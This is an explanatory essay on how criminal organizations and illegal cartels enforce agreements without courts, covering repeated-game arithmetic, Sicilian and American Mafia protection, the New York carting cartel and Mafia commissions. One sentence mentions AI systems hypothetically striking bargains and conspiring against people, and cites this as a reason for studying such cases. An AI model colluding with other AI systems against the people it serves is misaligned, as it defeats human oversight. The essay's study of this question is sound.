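# How criminal organizations and illegal cartels enforce agreements outside the law

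## How can an agreement hold when no court will enforce it?

Criminal organizations and illegal cartels depend on agreements as much as lawful businesses do. Their members buy on credit, hire staff, divide up territory and promise one another silence. No judge will order a smuggler to deliver or a firm to stick to a secretly fixed price, and anyone who asked for such an order would be admitting to a crime. Scholars use the term extralegal governance for rules, judgment and punishment supplied by people other than the state. It often fails within months, though it sometimes works for generations.

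Incognito Market, a website that sold illegal drugs from October 2020 to March 2024, handled the risk of cheating by holding buyers' money itself. Buyers and dealers did not know each other's identities, so a dealer who was paid first could send nothing, or something cheaper, and a buyer who received the parcel first could refuse to pay. *“Incognito Market” Owner Sentenced To 30 Years* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes how buyers deposited cryptocurrency in the site's own "bank", which passed it to the seller once the sale was complete, less a 5% fee. More than 640,000 transactions went through the site. The man who ran the bank could still steal from both sides, and sellers could still lie about the goods. In 2023, an undercover agent who bought "oxycodone", a prescription painkiller, on the site received fentanyl, a far stronger opioid.

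Everyone who makes an illegal agreement faces a commitment problem, the difficulty of making a promise believable when the promiser will later gain by breaking it. One remedy is third-party enforcement, in which an outsider punishes the cheat, as courts do for lawful contracts and a mafioso may do for unlawful ones. The other is a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) states that a party ends such an agreement if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing.

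Either remedy requires somebody to choose partners, detect cheating and punish it. In *On Modes of Economic Governance*, the economist Avinash Dixit (2001) identified detection and punishment as the two hard problems for traders who seldom meet the same partner twice. Choosing partners well reduces the need for both.

A murder contract in Guangxi, in southern China, failed after passing through five hitmen. According to Sixth Tone's *Guangxi Court Sentences Reluctant Hitmen* (2019), a property investor paid the first hitman 2 million yuan, then about $328,000, to kill a businessman who had sued his companies. The hitman kept half and hired a second man, and the job was passed on three more times. The fifth man was promised only 100,000 yuan. He went to the target, offered to help him fake his death, and photographed him tied up. The photographs satisfied everyone up the chain, but the target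 then went to the police, and a court convicted the investor and all five hitmen.

### The arithmetic of keeping a deal

The usual model of a self-enforcing agreement is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It originated in a 1950 experiment in which the researchers Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits Albert Tucker with the story about prison sentences that gave the game its name.

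Two parties each choose whether to keep a deal or cheat. If both keep it, each receives R. If only one cheats, the cheat receives T and the victim receives S. If both cheat, each receives P. The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. In a single round, cheating yields more whatever the other side does, so two calculating parties both cheat and end up with P, though both would have preferred R.

Repetition can change this. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a party values the next round against this one. Suppose each side keeps the deal until the other cheats, and from then on cheats for good. A party that always keeps the deal receives

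R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A party that cheats now receives T once and P ever after:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Keeping the deal is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiply through by (1 − δ) and rearrange, and the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator, T − R, is what a party gains today by cheating. The denominator, T − P, is the gap between the payoff from cheating once and the payoff in each round after the deal breaks down. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A party with a discount factor of 0.9 is well above that threshold, so keeping the deal is worth more to it (30) than cheating (14).

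Suppose there is an even chance after each round that an arrest ends the partnership. Dixit accounts for such a risk by multiplying the discount factor by the probability of surviving to the next round, which here gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. That is below 0.5, so the deal fails. Keeping it is now worth about 5.5 and cheating about 5.8. The parties are no greedier or less patient than before, but they have less future business to lose by cheating.

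Harsher punishment can make the agreement hold. If reprisals lower the payoff after a breakdown from 1 to 0.5, the minimum discount factor falls to 2/4.5, or about 0.44, so a discount factor of 0.45 is just enough. This is one reason violence is useful to people who cannot sue. The calculation assumes that the victim notices cheating at once. Slow detection weakens the threat, as price-fixing firms have found.

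Clearing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to cheat from the start, both will, however patient they are. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016) pooled experiments with 2,415 people who played for money. In the repeated games, a known probability of another round stood in for the discount factor. For one set of payoffs, where the formula puts the threshold at one third, the paper estimated how many players would cooperate at the start of their fifteenth game. The estimates were about 20% when the chance of another round was roughly one in ten, 50% when it was one in two, and 81% when it was nine in ten. So half the players can still cheat even when the chance of another round is well above the threshold. Beginners responded much less to the odds. An earlier paper by the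 same economists, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), found that when the chance of another round is below the threshold, cooperation falls to low levels as players gain experience.

The pooled data also show that people cooperate less when they lose more by being cheated, although the victim's payoff S does not appear in the formula. A smuggler who would be ruined by one lost shipment therefore has reason to avoid a deal that looks sound according to the formula. Talking helps people cooperate, even when what they say isn't binding. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler in which talking before play raised cooperation between people by 53 percentage points, mainly because players could propose cooperating and so learn what to expect of each other.

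The same reasoning applies to any parties whose agreements no court will enforce, criminal or not. The states in OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, break no law when they agree on how much oil each may produce. But no court enforces those limits, so they face the same problem as smugglers, though they operate openly. People concerned with AI study these cases because human courts would not enforce a bargain among AI systems conspiring against people either. The comparison has some support. Kasberger and colleagues, whose work Anwar and Georgalos review, found that the same economic factors govern cooperation in this game for people and for learning algorithms, though the two use different strategies. But AI systems also differ from criminals in ways that may make the analogy unreliable.

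### Why anyone would want to be sued

Lawful firms seldom have to rely on repetition alone. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) noted that textbooks list both the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. He argued that being open to lawsuits is a privilege because it gives the corporation the power to make a promise. A bank lends to a company because it can take the company to court. The company may wish it were immune once a dispute arises, but nobody would have lent to it if it could not be sued.

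Criminals cannot make promises that a court will enforce, and sometimes both sides suffer for it. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform, and would be better off if the promise could bind him, but once free he would have good reason to talk. One way out is for the prisoner to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that each can ruin the other. This compromising information serves as a hostage that secures the promise, but such information can also be used for blackmail. Hands Off Cain, in *four relatives were sentenced to death*, relayed a Chinese newspaper's account of a company chairman whose hired hitman began blackmailing him and his relatives over the planned murder. One of the chairman's cousins shot the hitman in 2003.

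Schelling also described ways to make agreements hold without a court. Two parties who would not trust each other with a million dollars can split the exchange into many small ones, so that neither risks more than one instalment and each can stop if the other does. This turns a single deal into a repeated one. When nobody can observe compliance, the parties can tie payment to something visible. For example, a politician who cannot see how a bribed voter voted can make the bribe conditional on winning the election. This is crude, since the voter may vote the other way and still be paid, but it is better than paying on trust.

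### What illegality takes away

According to the economist Peter Reuter's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (National Institute of Justice, 1985), illegality makes contracts unenforceable, lets the police seize a firm's assets, and exposes everyone in the firm to prison. Each participant therefore wants as few people as possible to know what he does. Employees are the greatest danger because they know the most and because the police will usually let a minor figure go in return for a more important one. A heroin wholesaler may use agents to hire the people who dilute the drug, so that these workers never learn his name. He can also pay above the going rate for loyalty or frighten his staff into it, but an employee who might be punished for somebody else's betrayal will want extra pay for the risk.

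Secrecy makes it hard for an illegal firm to grow. The firm keeps few written records because they could be used as evidence, so it has no audited books to show a lender. Reuter pointed out that a professional auditor for criminals would hardly solve this, because he would make an ideal informant. A lender also can't repossess collateral through a court, and if the owner goes to prison, it may be impossible to tell who owes the money. Advertising attracts police as well as customers, and rivals can counterfeit a brand that no trademark protects. Since the business is worth little without its founder, who may soon be dead or in jail, people have little reason to plan far ahead. The threat of arrest therefore makes outside help unavailable and lowers the discount factor on which self-enforcement depends.

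Reuter concluded that illegal firms tend to be smaller and shorter-lived than lawful firms in the same trade. He had evidence from New York in the mid-1970s, where he and Jonathan Rubinstein found that many small, often short-lived businesses ran bookmaking, loansharking and illegal lotteries. One group of sports bookmakers tried to fix prices and failed badly because it could not identify and coerce all the other bookmakers its customers could turn to. Reuter allowed for exceptions, chiefly where a single police authority can in effect sell one operator a monopoly.

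In *The paradoxes of organized crime*, the criminologist Letizia Paoli (2002) similarly observes that illegal sellers cannot call on the state for help and must also hide from it. For example, she describes Colombia's Medellín and Cali drug cartels, which many people took for criminal multinationals, as loose coalitions of family businesses that pooled shipments to spread the risk of seizure. The cocaine often travelled in small bundles, with a colour or other mark for each owner. The Medellín coalition fell apart quickly after its leader, Pablo Escobar, died. Shipping agreements in Cali survived only on a smaller scale after the cartel's leaders were arrested.

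Some criminal organizations have lasted, including the Sicilian Cosa Nostra, the Calabrian 'Ndrangheta and the Japanese Yakuza. Paoli does not count them against her argument, because they are older than the modern drug trade and did not grow out of it, so whatever holds them together came from outside the market for illegal goods.

Incognito Market is harder for Reuter and Paoli to explain. It had branding, advertising, customer service and more than 1,800 sellers, and they thought illegality ruled out much of this. Software that hides users' identities seems to have made it easier for an illegal business to market itself. It did less to help the business survive, since the site lasted about three and a half years.

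### Who restrains the punisher?

Incognito's operator, Rui-Siang Lin, closed the site himself in March 2024 and stole at least $1 million of users' deposits. He then threatened to publish users' records unless they paid him. Krebs on Security (2024), a site that covers computer crime, reported that the demands ran from $100 for the smallest sellers to $20,000 for the largest. The operators said they had kept messages that users believed Incognito had encrypted or deleted. A federal judge later sentenced Lin to 30 years in prison.

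Dixit had described this danger two decades earlier, writing that a private enforcer must somehow promise not to use what he knows for extortion or double-crossing. Skaperdas (2001), in *The political economy of organized crime*, described the same problem in terms of force. Private protection is the service of guarding people, property and deals against cheating and theft, sold by someone other than the state. A protector can enforce his customers' agreements with other people, but it is unclear who would enforce his own agreement with his customers. He may turn his guns on them. If they hire a second protector to watch the first, they face the same problem with the second.

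The remaining restraint on the enforcer is its own stake in future business. Dixit thought this could be substantial, because two traders may meet only once while each deals with the same enforcer repeatedly. Incognito's figures allow a rough estimate of how large the stake has to be. A 5% fee on $105 million of sales over 41 months comes to about $128,000 a month, so a theft of $1 million was worth roughly eight months of average fees. Whatever Lin's own reasons were, stealing that much would be a loss for an operator who expected to stay in business for years and a gain for one who expected arrest within a few months. Brett Johnson, a convicted former cybercriminal, told Krebs on Security that every such market ends in theft by its operators unless the police get there first. That is surely too sweeping, but it fits a business whose owners are anonymous and can vanish. An enforcer whom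 everybody in town knows by name, and who means to stay there, has more to lose by cheating.

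## What does the Sicilian Mafia sell when it guarantees a deal?

The sociologist Diego Gambetta argues in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) that the Mafia is an industry whose product is private protection. In his account, people who trust one another little will pay for a guarantee that their property is safe and that their business partners will behave. The Mafia has done business in the same towns since the nineteenth century, and its customers know where to find it. Gambetta drew much of his evidence from the confessions of eight Mafia members and from the trials that followed.

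The idea goes back to Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner who published a report on his travels in Sicily in 1876. As Gambetta (2000) explains in *Mafia*, Franchetti reasoned that Sicilians did not trust the courts to be fair or the police to protect them. Since nobody could count on the law to punish a cheat, they were wary of dealing with anyone outside a small circle. An ambitious man could get ahead in what Franchetti called the "industry of violence", and respectable people used his services. Gambetta adds that there had to be something to gain. The Mafia grew up in cities and thriving farming areas, but not where people barely fed themselves.

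### The breeder, the butcher and Peppe

In getAbstract's summary of a book by Dixit, a Sicilian cattle breeder describes his trade. When a butcher comes to buy an animal, each man knows that the other wants to cheat him. So they turn to "Peppe", the local mafioso, who "makes" them agree and takes a cut. In effect, Peppe promises the butcher a healthy animal and the breeder his money.

The payoffs are the same as before: 3 for each man if both keep the deal, 5 for a man who cheats an honest partner, and 1 each if both cheat. If the two will never meet again, both cheat. But if each expects Peppe to inflict a loss of more than 2 on him for cheating, then cheating an honest partner brings less than 3, and he does better to keep the deal. The guarantee raises each man's payoff from 1 to 3, so each should be willing to give Peppe anything up to 2 for it. This third-party enforcement works even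 between strangers.

If both men believe the threat, Peppe never has to carry it out. Franchetti remarked that reputation is enough. According to Gambetta, many mafiosi began their careers with violent acts and then relied on the reputation they had earned, which suited them because violence takes resources and invites revenge. A former estate manager told the anthropologist Anton Blok that cattle thieves stopped coming once the estate hired a mafioso as its guard. The guard drew a yearly salary but rarely inspected the farm, because he had let people know he was watching over it.

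### Why a guarantor needs some distrust

Such a guarantor may help his client cheat an outsider. The best account of this comes from Naples, where the camorra is the local counterpart of the Mafia. In 1863 a coachman there complained that he had bought a terrible horse because his protector was in jail. The protector used to check the sales at the horse market and took a tip from both buyer and seller. The year before, he had helped the coachman, who thought him a great gentleman, pass off a blind horse as a good one.

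Gambetta asks why the protector did not vouch for every seller in the market. He could not have checked all their horses, and a bad one sold without his knowledge would have damaged his name. Sellers could also have avoided the fee, since buyers would have trusted them anyway. Worst for him, buyers and sellers might have come to trust each other directly and stopped needing him. So he vouched for a few sellers at the expense of the rest, and those few tipped him partly for making buyers believe them and partly for choosing them over their competitors.

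The sale of the blind horse may have advertised protection by reminding everyone what happens to people without a protector. Gambetta thinks a mafioso has an interest in "regulated injections of distrust" for this reason. He also allows for a simpler explanation, that the buyer was a stranger not worth protecting for a single sale, and one coachman's story isn't enough to tell which is right.

Protection against theft creates its own demand in a different way. In *Land Reform, the Market for Protection and the Origins of the Sicilian Mafia*, the economist Oriana Bandiera (2002) starts from the fact that a guard on one estate sends thieves to the next, just as a car alarm sends them to the next car. Each owner therefore values protection most when few others have it, and will pay to stop others from getting it.

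Suppose two owners hold equal shares of land yielding 100 a year, so each has an income of 50. Bandits take everything from an owner who has no protection, and the Mafia can keep at most 75 of the 100 safe. If only one owner has protection, he keeps all 50, but if both have it, each keeps 37.5. The first owner would therefore pay up to 12.5 to keep the second from getting protection, and the second must pay that much to get it. The same is true in reverse, so each pays 12.5 and the Mafia collects 25.

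With four owners, each has an income of 25 and, when all have protection, keeps 18.75 before paying the Mafia. Any three of them would each pay 6.25 to have the fourth left unprotected, so the fourth must pay 18.75 for protection, which is all that it saves him. The Mafia now collects 75 in total from the same land, although it guards no more than before.

In this model, the Mafia would earn nothing if it could stop every theft, because the owners would have no reason to outbid one another. With four owners, it earns the most by protecting three quarters of the income. Bandiera concludes that the Mafia profits from tolerating some theft and perhaps even from commissioning it. She also argues that the landowners would all have been better off if none of them had paid, since the bandits would then have spread their thefts among them. But an owner who refused on his own would have drawn the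 thieves to his land.

### Where the Mafia took root

Sicily formally abolished feudalism in 1812. Until then the barons had kept private armies to guard their fields. According to figures that Bandiera cites, the number of large landowners rose from about 2,000 to 20,000 between 1812 and 1860, while the whole island usually had fewer than 350 policemen. Many policemen were former bandits, and some colluded with their old associates. The barons' former guards could now work for anyone who paid them.

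Bandiera tested her model on 70 towns in western Sicily, using a parliamentary survey from 1881. She graded Mafia activity from 0 to 3 based on what each town's prosecutor had said. She gave a 3 to a town where the prosecutor wrote that the Mafia "rules as a king". Mayors had reported whether most of the land lay in large or smaller holdings. The Mafia was significantly active in only 3 of the 15 towns where large estates prevailed, compared with about half of the towns with smaller holdings. The difference remained when she compared towns within the same province and allowed for the share of land under vines. But she had no measure of how many bandits there were or how good the local police were. If small owners got worse policing, the same pattern could appear without any bidding between them.

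Lemons also mattered, perhaps more than the division of land. Demand for them soared after the Royal Navy adopted lemon juice against scurvy in the 1790s. Groves were extremely profitable, but they took years to mature, and a thief could strip the fruit from a tree in one night. Growers hired mafiosi as guards and as go-betweens with exporters. Once a grower had agreed a sale, a fruit on top of the gate showed passers-by that the grove was protected.

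In their original answers to the same parliamentary inquiry, judges from 143 places across the island named the most common crime in their district and its causes. The answers for 51 places pointed to the mafia. Places that grew citrus were about 20 percentage points more likely to be among the 51, after controlling for other crops and land policy. Land reforms also raised the likelihood, but so did large plantations, which fits poorly with Bandiera's result. How finely the land was divided, when measured directly, made no clear difference.

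Both patterns are what we would expect if landowners with valuable property hired guards because the state did not provide them. But a rich lemon grove would attract extortionists as surely as it would need protection, so a map of the Mafia cannot show who approached whom. At least some owners did the hiring. A parliamentary report of 1876, which Bandiera quotes, says that landowners came to prefer the most violent bandits as guards, using one criminal's reputation as a defence against the others.

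### Protection from competitors

According to a Sicilian proverb, your enemy is the man in your own trade, and the Mafia has long sold protection against competitors too. By 1876 it was enforcing an agreement among millers near Palermo. In *Conspiracy among the many*, Gambetta and Reuter (1996) compared cases from Sicily and the United States and found that mafiosi's most important service to lawful industries is enforcing agreements that divide up the market. They concluded that the firms' owners often benefit most.

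A handful of large firms may be able to police a price-fixing cartel themselves, but hundreds of small ones will struggle, as New York's bookmakers did. Reuter (1984), in *Regulating Rackets*, counted about 300 firms among the city's commercial rubbish collectors, known as carters, and the largest had fewer than 20 trucks. The firms offered much the same service, and nothing obvious stopped a newcomer from buying a truck. Yet the carters had divided up the customers among themselves, under a scheme that members of the American Mafia had set up and kept going.

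Each customer "belonged" to the carter who had served that site first. If two carters claimed the same customer, they took their ledgers to a trade association grievance committee that included a mafioso. The committee usually ruled for the carter with the earlier entry. If the customer could not go back to his "owner", the other carter had to hand over a customer of similar value or pay a fixed multiple of the monthly bill. Two carters forged old ledger pages and scuffed them to look worn. After they were caught, the committee demanded outside evidence, such as a bill.

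The mafioso favoured carters he had ties to, but he had no stake in most disputes, and the rulings seem to have been fairly objective. One informant said that in two decades he had never heard of anyone defying the committee. Reuter attributes this compliance to the threat of force implied by the mafioso's presence. In the 1950s racketeers had also used a truck drivers' union to discipline carters, and had set up "whip" companies that undercut disobedient firms to take their customers.

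The high prices the carters paid each other for customers show their confidence in these arrangements. In 1979 the city revoked the licence of New York Carting, whose trucks and other physical assets were worth less than $1 million. Its rivals bought the business in pieces for more than $10 million in total, even though they could have waited a few months and picked up its customers for nothing. The going rate was about forty times a customer's monthly bill, or $4,000 for one who paid $100 a month. At the profit margin the city allowed, the buyer would have earned only $132 a year from such a customer.

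Reuter used these prices to estimate what the scheme cost the carters' customers. He assumed that in a competitive market a carter could sell a customer for at most ten months' billings, which leaves an excess of thirty months' billings. The industry billed about $10 million a month, so protection from competition was worth about $300 million. At a 12% annual return, that implies overcharging of $36 million a year, or 30% of billings. Reuter considered this estimate cautious. In a later essay, *Cartage Industry in New York* (1993), he put the price increase at up to 50% in the region's markets.

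The Mafia took a small share of the gain from the deals it guaranteed. *Endogenous Monitoring in a Partnership Game* (Sanktjohanser, 2017) collects the available figures. On Long Island in the mid-1980s, the carters paid the Mafia about $400,000 a year out of estimated profits of more than $10 million. In New York's concrete industry, it charged 2% of the contract price. A pasta cartel in 1930s Chicago paid it a quarter of a cent per pound, plus a fee for each pasta press. The cartel sold pasta at 7.5 to 9 cents per pound when it cost about 6.5 cents elsewhere, so the per-pound charge was between a tenth and a quarter of the markup.

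Sanktjohanser argues that the Mafia limited its fee, even though the firms could not collude without it, because a high fee would have destroyed the agreement. Small firms with no spare trucks and little access to credit value money now much more than money later, so they have a low discount factor. A fee makes staying in the agreement less valuable and cheating more tempting. With the payoffs used above, a fee of 0.5 per round raises the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the agreement from 0.5 to 0.625, if a firm that cheats also stops paying. In her model the Mafia only monitors the firms, though she says that giving it the power to punish would not change the results qualitatively.

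Reuter was too pessimistic in fearing that prosecuting the carters would only strengthen them. Fourteen criminal investigations since 1956 had failed to break their price-fixing scheme, and headlines about racketeers gave honest firms another reason to stay away. When Brooklyn prosecutors secretly started their own carting firm in 1972, it met with the retaliation that others feared. But Recycling Today's *Book Details NYC Cartel* recounts how a detective spent several years inside the cartel posing as an executive of a paper-recycling firm, and the scheme ended in the mid-1990s. The national firm Browning-Ferris entered the market while prosecutors were at work, and the city passed a strict licensing law in 1996. Some customers' costs fell by half, and the World Trade Center's annual bill reportedly dropped from $2.7 million to $675,000.

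### When is protection real?

Many people would call all of this extortion, but Gambetta reserves that term for cases where the person offering protection is himself the threat. Franchetti had already seen how hard this distinction is to apply. He called the difference between a harm avoided and a benefit gained "up to a point artificial". A trader who pays so that the Mafia will leave him alone may also get help against bandits, cheats and competitors.

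Gambetta and Reuter accept that Mafia protection is sometimes rapacious and unreliable, but they argue that customers' behaviour shows it is often genuine. The Neapolitan coachman, for example, missed his protector. In 2008 an investigation in Palermo found that Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian Mafia, was taking a fee to keep wholesale meat prices high. Sanktjohanser reports that the case came to light when a trader complained to the Mafia that a competitor was not charging the agreed price. The trader probably would not have complained to the Mafia if it had only been extorting money.

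Investigators on Long Island recorded a mafioso who was embarrassed to collect money from garbage carters because police attention kept him from dealing with a hauler who competed for their customers. He evidently thought he owed the carters something in return. To the hauler, though, the Mafia was only a threat, and the businesses the carters served paid inflated prices without getting any protection. So a payment that buys a real service for one person can also pay for the coercion of another. Bandiera makes a similar point about Sicily, where the Mafia gained power and a violent reputation by serving the upper classes, then used both to extort money from others.

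Slow courts still give people a reason to want the service. Braccioli (2026) notes that Italian courts took an average of 514 days to decide a civil or commercial case at first instance in 2016, against a European average of 233. In 1990 the anti-Mafia judge Giovanni Falcone acknowledged that people commonly turned to the local "man of honour" because the courts were so slow. This evidence does not show how many Sicilians now pay the Mafia willingly.

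Another objection is that the Mafia governs as well as trades. *Institutional Mistrust, Instrumental Trust, and the Privatization of Law* describes it as a territorial ruler that imposes unwritten rules and skews economic opportunities towards its affiliates and backers. This seems right, and Gambetta's account supports much of it. He says that the Mafia tolerates no competition and that enforcing monopolies is its most important activity. Nineteenth-century villages generally had only one group, and when another tried to move in, the two fought instead of cutting their prices. A landowner could not switch to a cheaper mafioso, and Franchetti thought that a landowner who went to the law instead ran a high risk of being shot. The fee he paid was therefore closer to a tax than a price, even if he got something in return.

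The Mafia is also a brotherhood, and a theory about what it sells to outsiders cannot fully explain why its members stay loyal. Gambetta does not deny this. He says that people cooperate out of fear, economic interest, shared values and personal ties, and that the Mafia relies on all four at once. These motives are hard to tell apart in practice. Franchetti, for example, could not tell whether people kept the code of silence out of faith or fear.

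Loyalty within one Mafia family does not help when a deal involves two families. If the breeder's protector and the butcher's protector belong to different families, each has promised to back his own customer, and neither has authority over the other. They can fight or find someone whose ruling both will accept. Mafia bosses later gave the job of making such rulings to a commission.

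## How do crime families settle disputes with one another?

A Mafia family is a local unit with its own boss and territory, and its members don't have to be related. A boss can order almost anything inside his family, including a member's death, but he has no authority over another boss's men.

*Cosa Nostra Courts* (Thompson, 2022), an economic study of the American Mafia based on declassified FBI reports, describes a dispute in the early 1960s between Jimmy, a Philadelphia mafioso, and Sam, a member of another family. Jimmy's boss, Angelo Bruno, was a close friend of Sam, so Jimmy approached Bruno through an intermediary. Bruno told Sam that he could only advise him, since Sam was not one of his men. The Commission, a standing council of bosses, set rules for the families and judged disputes between them. But Bruno badly wanted the two men to settle, because he thought a hearing there would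 make everyone look "ridiculous".

### The American Commission

The American families set up the Commission in 1931, after a short war in New York. Newspaper reports of the shootings had caused an uproar. According to an FBI informant, the police told Joe Masseria, who led one side, to stop the fighting or they would arrest everybody.

At the time of the FBI reports, the Commission consisted of the bosses of nine powerful families, five of them from New York, and decided by majority vote. It also heard appeals from members who thought their own boss had judged them unfairly, but they had to appeal through that same boss, which probably discouraged many of them from trying.

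Families agreed to stay out of one another's territory. No member could strike another, and even a slap was a serious offence. The rules also forbade bombs and the murder of police, politicians and journalists. Only a boss could order a killing, and killing a boss required the Commission's consent. Each family elected its own boss, but the other bosses had to recognize him. New York families also showed each other the names of proposed members and agreed on periods when nobody would be admitted. Without limits on admission, one family could have outgrown the rest.

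Most quarrels never reached the Commission. In Buffalo, Carl Rizzo accused two brothers, Sam and Joseph Brocato, of keeping money from a loansharking business the three of them ran. In a case like this, a member first complained to his captain, who questioned witnesses and tried to arrange a settlement. If that failed, the boss held a hearing at which a captain or the family's adviser usually spoke for each side, and nobody could leave the room until it was over. The penalties ranged from censure to death. Rizzo's boss ruled within two days of hearing about the quarrel. In 1956, by comparison, non-jury cases in American state courts took an average of six and a half months to come to trial.

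A 1963 plot tested the Commission's sanctions. In the usual account, two New York bosses, Joseph Magliocco and Joseph Bonanno, planned to have two other bosses killed. Joseph Colombo, whom Magliocco had chosen for the job, warned the targets instead. When the Commission summoned both plotters, Magliocco came and confessed. The other bosses fined him, made him retire and put Colombo in charge of his family. Bonanno stayed away. The Commission declared him deposed and backed a replacement, but many of his men stayed loyal, and his family fought over the succession for years.

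### Why a boss would accept limits

Thompson argues that the American Mafia's most valuable asset was its low profile. All the members benefited from it, but each was tempted to damage it for his own gain, because he could win a dispute by shooting his opponent while the police attention that followed affected everyone. Members quarrelled often because they were forbidden to write anything down, and unwritten agreements left a lot unsettled. Families had also recruited many of them for their willingness to use violence.

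Suppose killing a troublesome bookmaker brings a family $100,000, and the resulting investigation costs each of New York's five families $40,000. The family that does the killing comes out $60,000 ahead, but the five together lose $100,000. If every family does this once, each gains $100,000 from its own killing and loses $200,000 to the five investigations. All five would be better off under a rule against such killings, but each would still be tempted to break it.

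A boss loses more from police attention than any one of his soldiers does. In Thompson's example, an investigation costs each of a family's 100 members $10. If the boss takes 10% of what they earn, he loses $100. This explains why bosses spent so much time settling quarrels. In 1967 a soldier named Tommy Altamura asked permission to kill an associate, Tony Esperti, in Miami Beach, and his superiors refused because there had been too many murders in Miami recently. Altamura was shot dead soon after in front of six witnesses, and Esperti went to prison for life. Two members then had to go to New York to explain themselves.

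But a boss who wants peace won't necessarily judge fairly, since ruling for the more dangerous man may be the quickest way to get it. Thompson answers that a loser who feels cheated may start shooting anyway, and that bosses hated the embarrassment of being overruled by the Commission. Most Commission members had no money or relatives at stake in a given case, so they could be more impartial.

Much of his evidence that the system worked comes from people who belonged to it, including Bonanno, who praised the Commission in his memoirs as "an agent of harmony" even though he had allegedly plotted to murder two of its members. Still, the FBI doubted as late as the early 1950s that a national Mafia existed, which suggests that the families were keeping fairly quiet.

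Thompson also points to the Calabrian 'Ndrangheta, which long had no council with the power to stop a feud. Its custom obliged men to avenge an injury, and even the most respected mafiosi had no right to intervene. After a war that killed about 700 people, the clans created a council called La Provincia in 1991 and had to bring disputes to it before taking up arms. Feuds then declined sharply. Thompson infers that mafias build such councils when police attention becomes damaging, as it did in New York in 1931. He may be right, but families also lose men and money in a war, and the timing doesn't show whether those losses or police attention mattered more.

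His comparison of murder rates is weaker than it looks. Mafia killings averaged 0.43 a year per 100,000 residents in New York City from 1970 to 2003, and 2.6 in Calabria from 1983 to 2012. But New York had more than seven million people and Calabria about two million, so these rates mean roughly 30 killings a year in New York and 50 in Calabria. The difference in risk to an individual mafioso was probably much smaller than the sixfold difference in rates.

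Joseph Valachi, a soldier in New York's Genovese family, thought daily hearings kept the peace "until one of the bosses goes crazy" and wants to rule all the families. The peace in Sicily broke down in more or less this way.

### How the Corleonesi captured the Sicilian commission

Sicilian bosses used to settle quarrels at occasional meetings and relied on the families to carry out their decisions. In 1957 they turned these meetings into a permanent commission for the province of Palermo. Thompson links the change to the heroin trade. A harsh American drug law of 1956 led many bosses in the United States to forbid their men to deal in drugs, and the Bonanno family encouraged the Sicilians to take on more of the trade. Smuggling across several countries made violent quarrels at home more damaging.

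Each member of the Sicilian commission represented a district, or *mandamento*, of about three neighbouring families. Tommaso Buscetta, a mafioso who later testified for the state, said that at first no family boss could sit on the commission, because one of its purposes was to protect ordinary members from their bosses. Nobody could kill a member of the Mafia without the commission's consent. For a killing on a family's territory, that family's boss also had to approve. Families were supposed to circulate the names of recruits so that others could object. The commission could also appoint a temporary head for a family that had lost its boss.

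The commission lasted about six years. In 1962 several mafiosi financed a heroin shipment to New York, where the buyers paid less than expected, saying some of it was missing. The investors suspected Calcedonio Di Pisa, who had handled the shipment in Sicily. The commission heard the case and cleared him, but two of the investors, the brothers Angelo and Salvatore La Barbera, rejected the verdict. Gunmen killed Di Pisa that December. The La Barberas' enemies blamed them and retaliated, and Salvatore disappeared within weeks. Buscetta later said that another boss, Michele Cavataio, had killed Di Pisa to start a war between the others. If so, the commission's members, who had no police force to investigate the killing, had punished the wrong men.

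In June 1963 a car bomb on the outskirts of Palermo killed seven policemen. The year before, after 15 years of failed requests, Parliament had created a commission of inquiry into the Mafia. Parliament then dissolved two days after the commission was installed. Paoli, in *Organised Crime in Italy*, thinks the inquiry would probably never have resumed without the bomb. The police made mass arrests, many bosses fled, and the Mafia's own commission broke up.

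Around 1970, Gaetano Badalamenti, Stefano Bontate and Luciano Leggio began to rebuild the commission. Leggio was the boss of the family from Corleone, a town inland from Palermo. He was often in hiding or in prison, so his deputy, Salvatore Riina, usually took his place. By the mid-1970s a full commission was meeting again, with Badalamenti at its head.

Riina and his allies, known as the Corleonesi, broke the commission's rules, and nobody stopped them. The commission had banned kidnapping in Sicily because it brought in the police. In 1975 the Corleonesi kidnapped the father-in-law of Nino Salvo, a rich tax collector who was close to Bontate and Badalamenti. Neither boss could get the victim back or punish anyone for taking him. The Corleonesi kept the names of their recruits secret, so the other bosses did not know how many men they had. Riina also won over members of other families. In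 1978 the commission expelled Badalamenti, and Michele Greco, who sided with the Corleonesi, took over as its head.

By 1981 Riina had most of the commission behind him. His gunmen killed Bontate in April of that year and another leading boss, Salvatore Inzerillo, in May. They then killed hundreds of the two men's relatives, friends and followers. The rule that only the commission could authorize the killing of a member now favoured the attackers, because anyone who avenged Bontate broke it. Riina's side redrew districts and gave the vacant seats to loyal men.

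A council like this has only the force its members supply. It can punish one family if the others are willing to fight, but a boss who wins the others over one at a time ends up controlling both the verdicts and the men who carry them out. The commission was meant to restrain the bosses, but it left no one to restrain a boss who controlled it. The American Commission may have avoided this because five families of comparable strength shared New York, though Bonanno's plot suggests that it was partly luck.

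### Do councils reduce killing?

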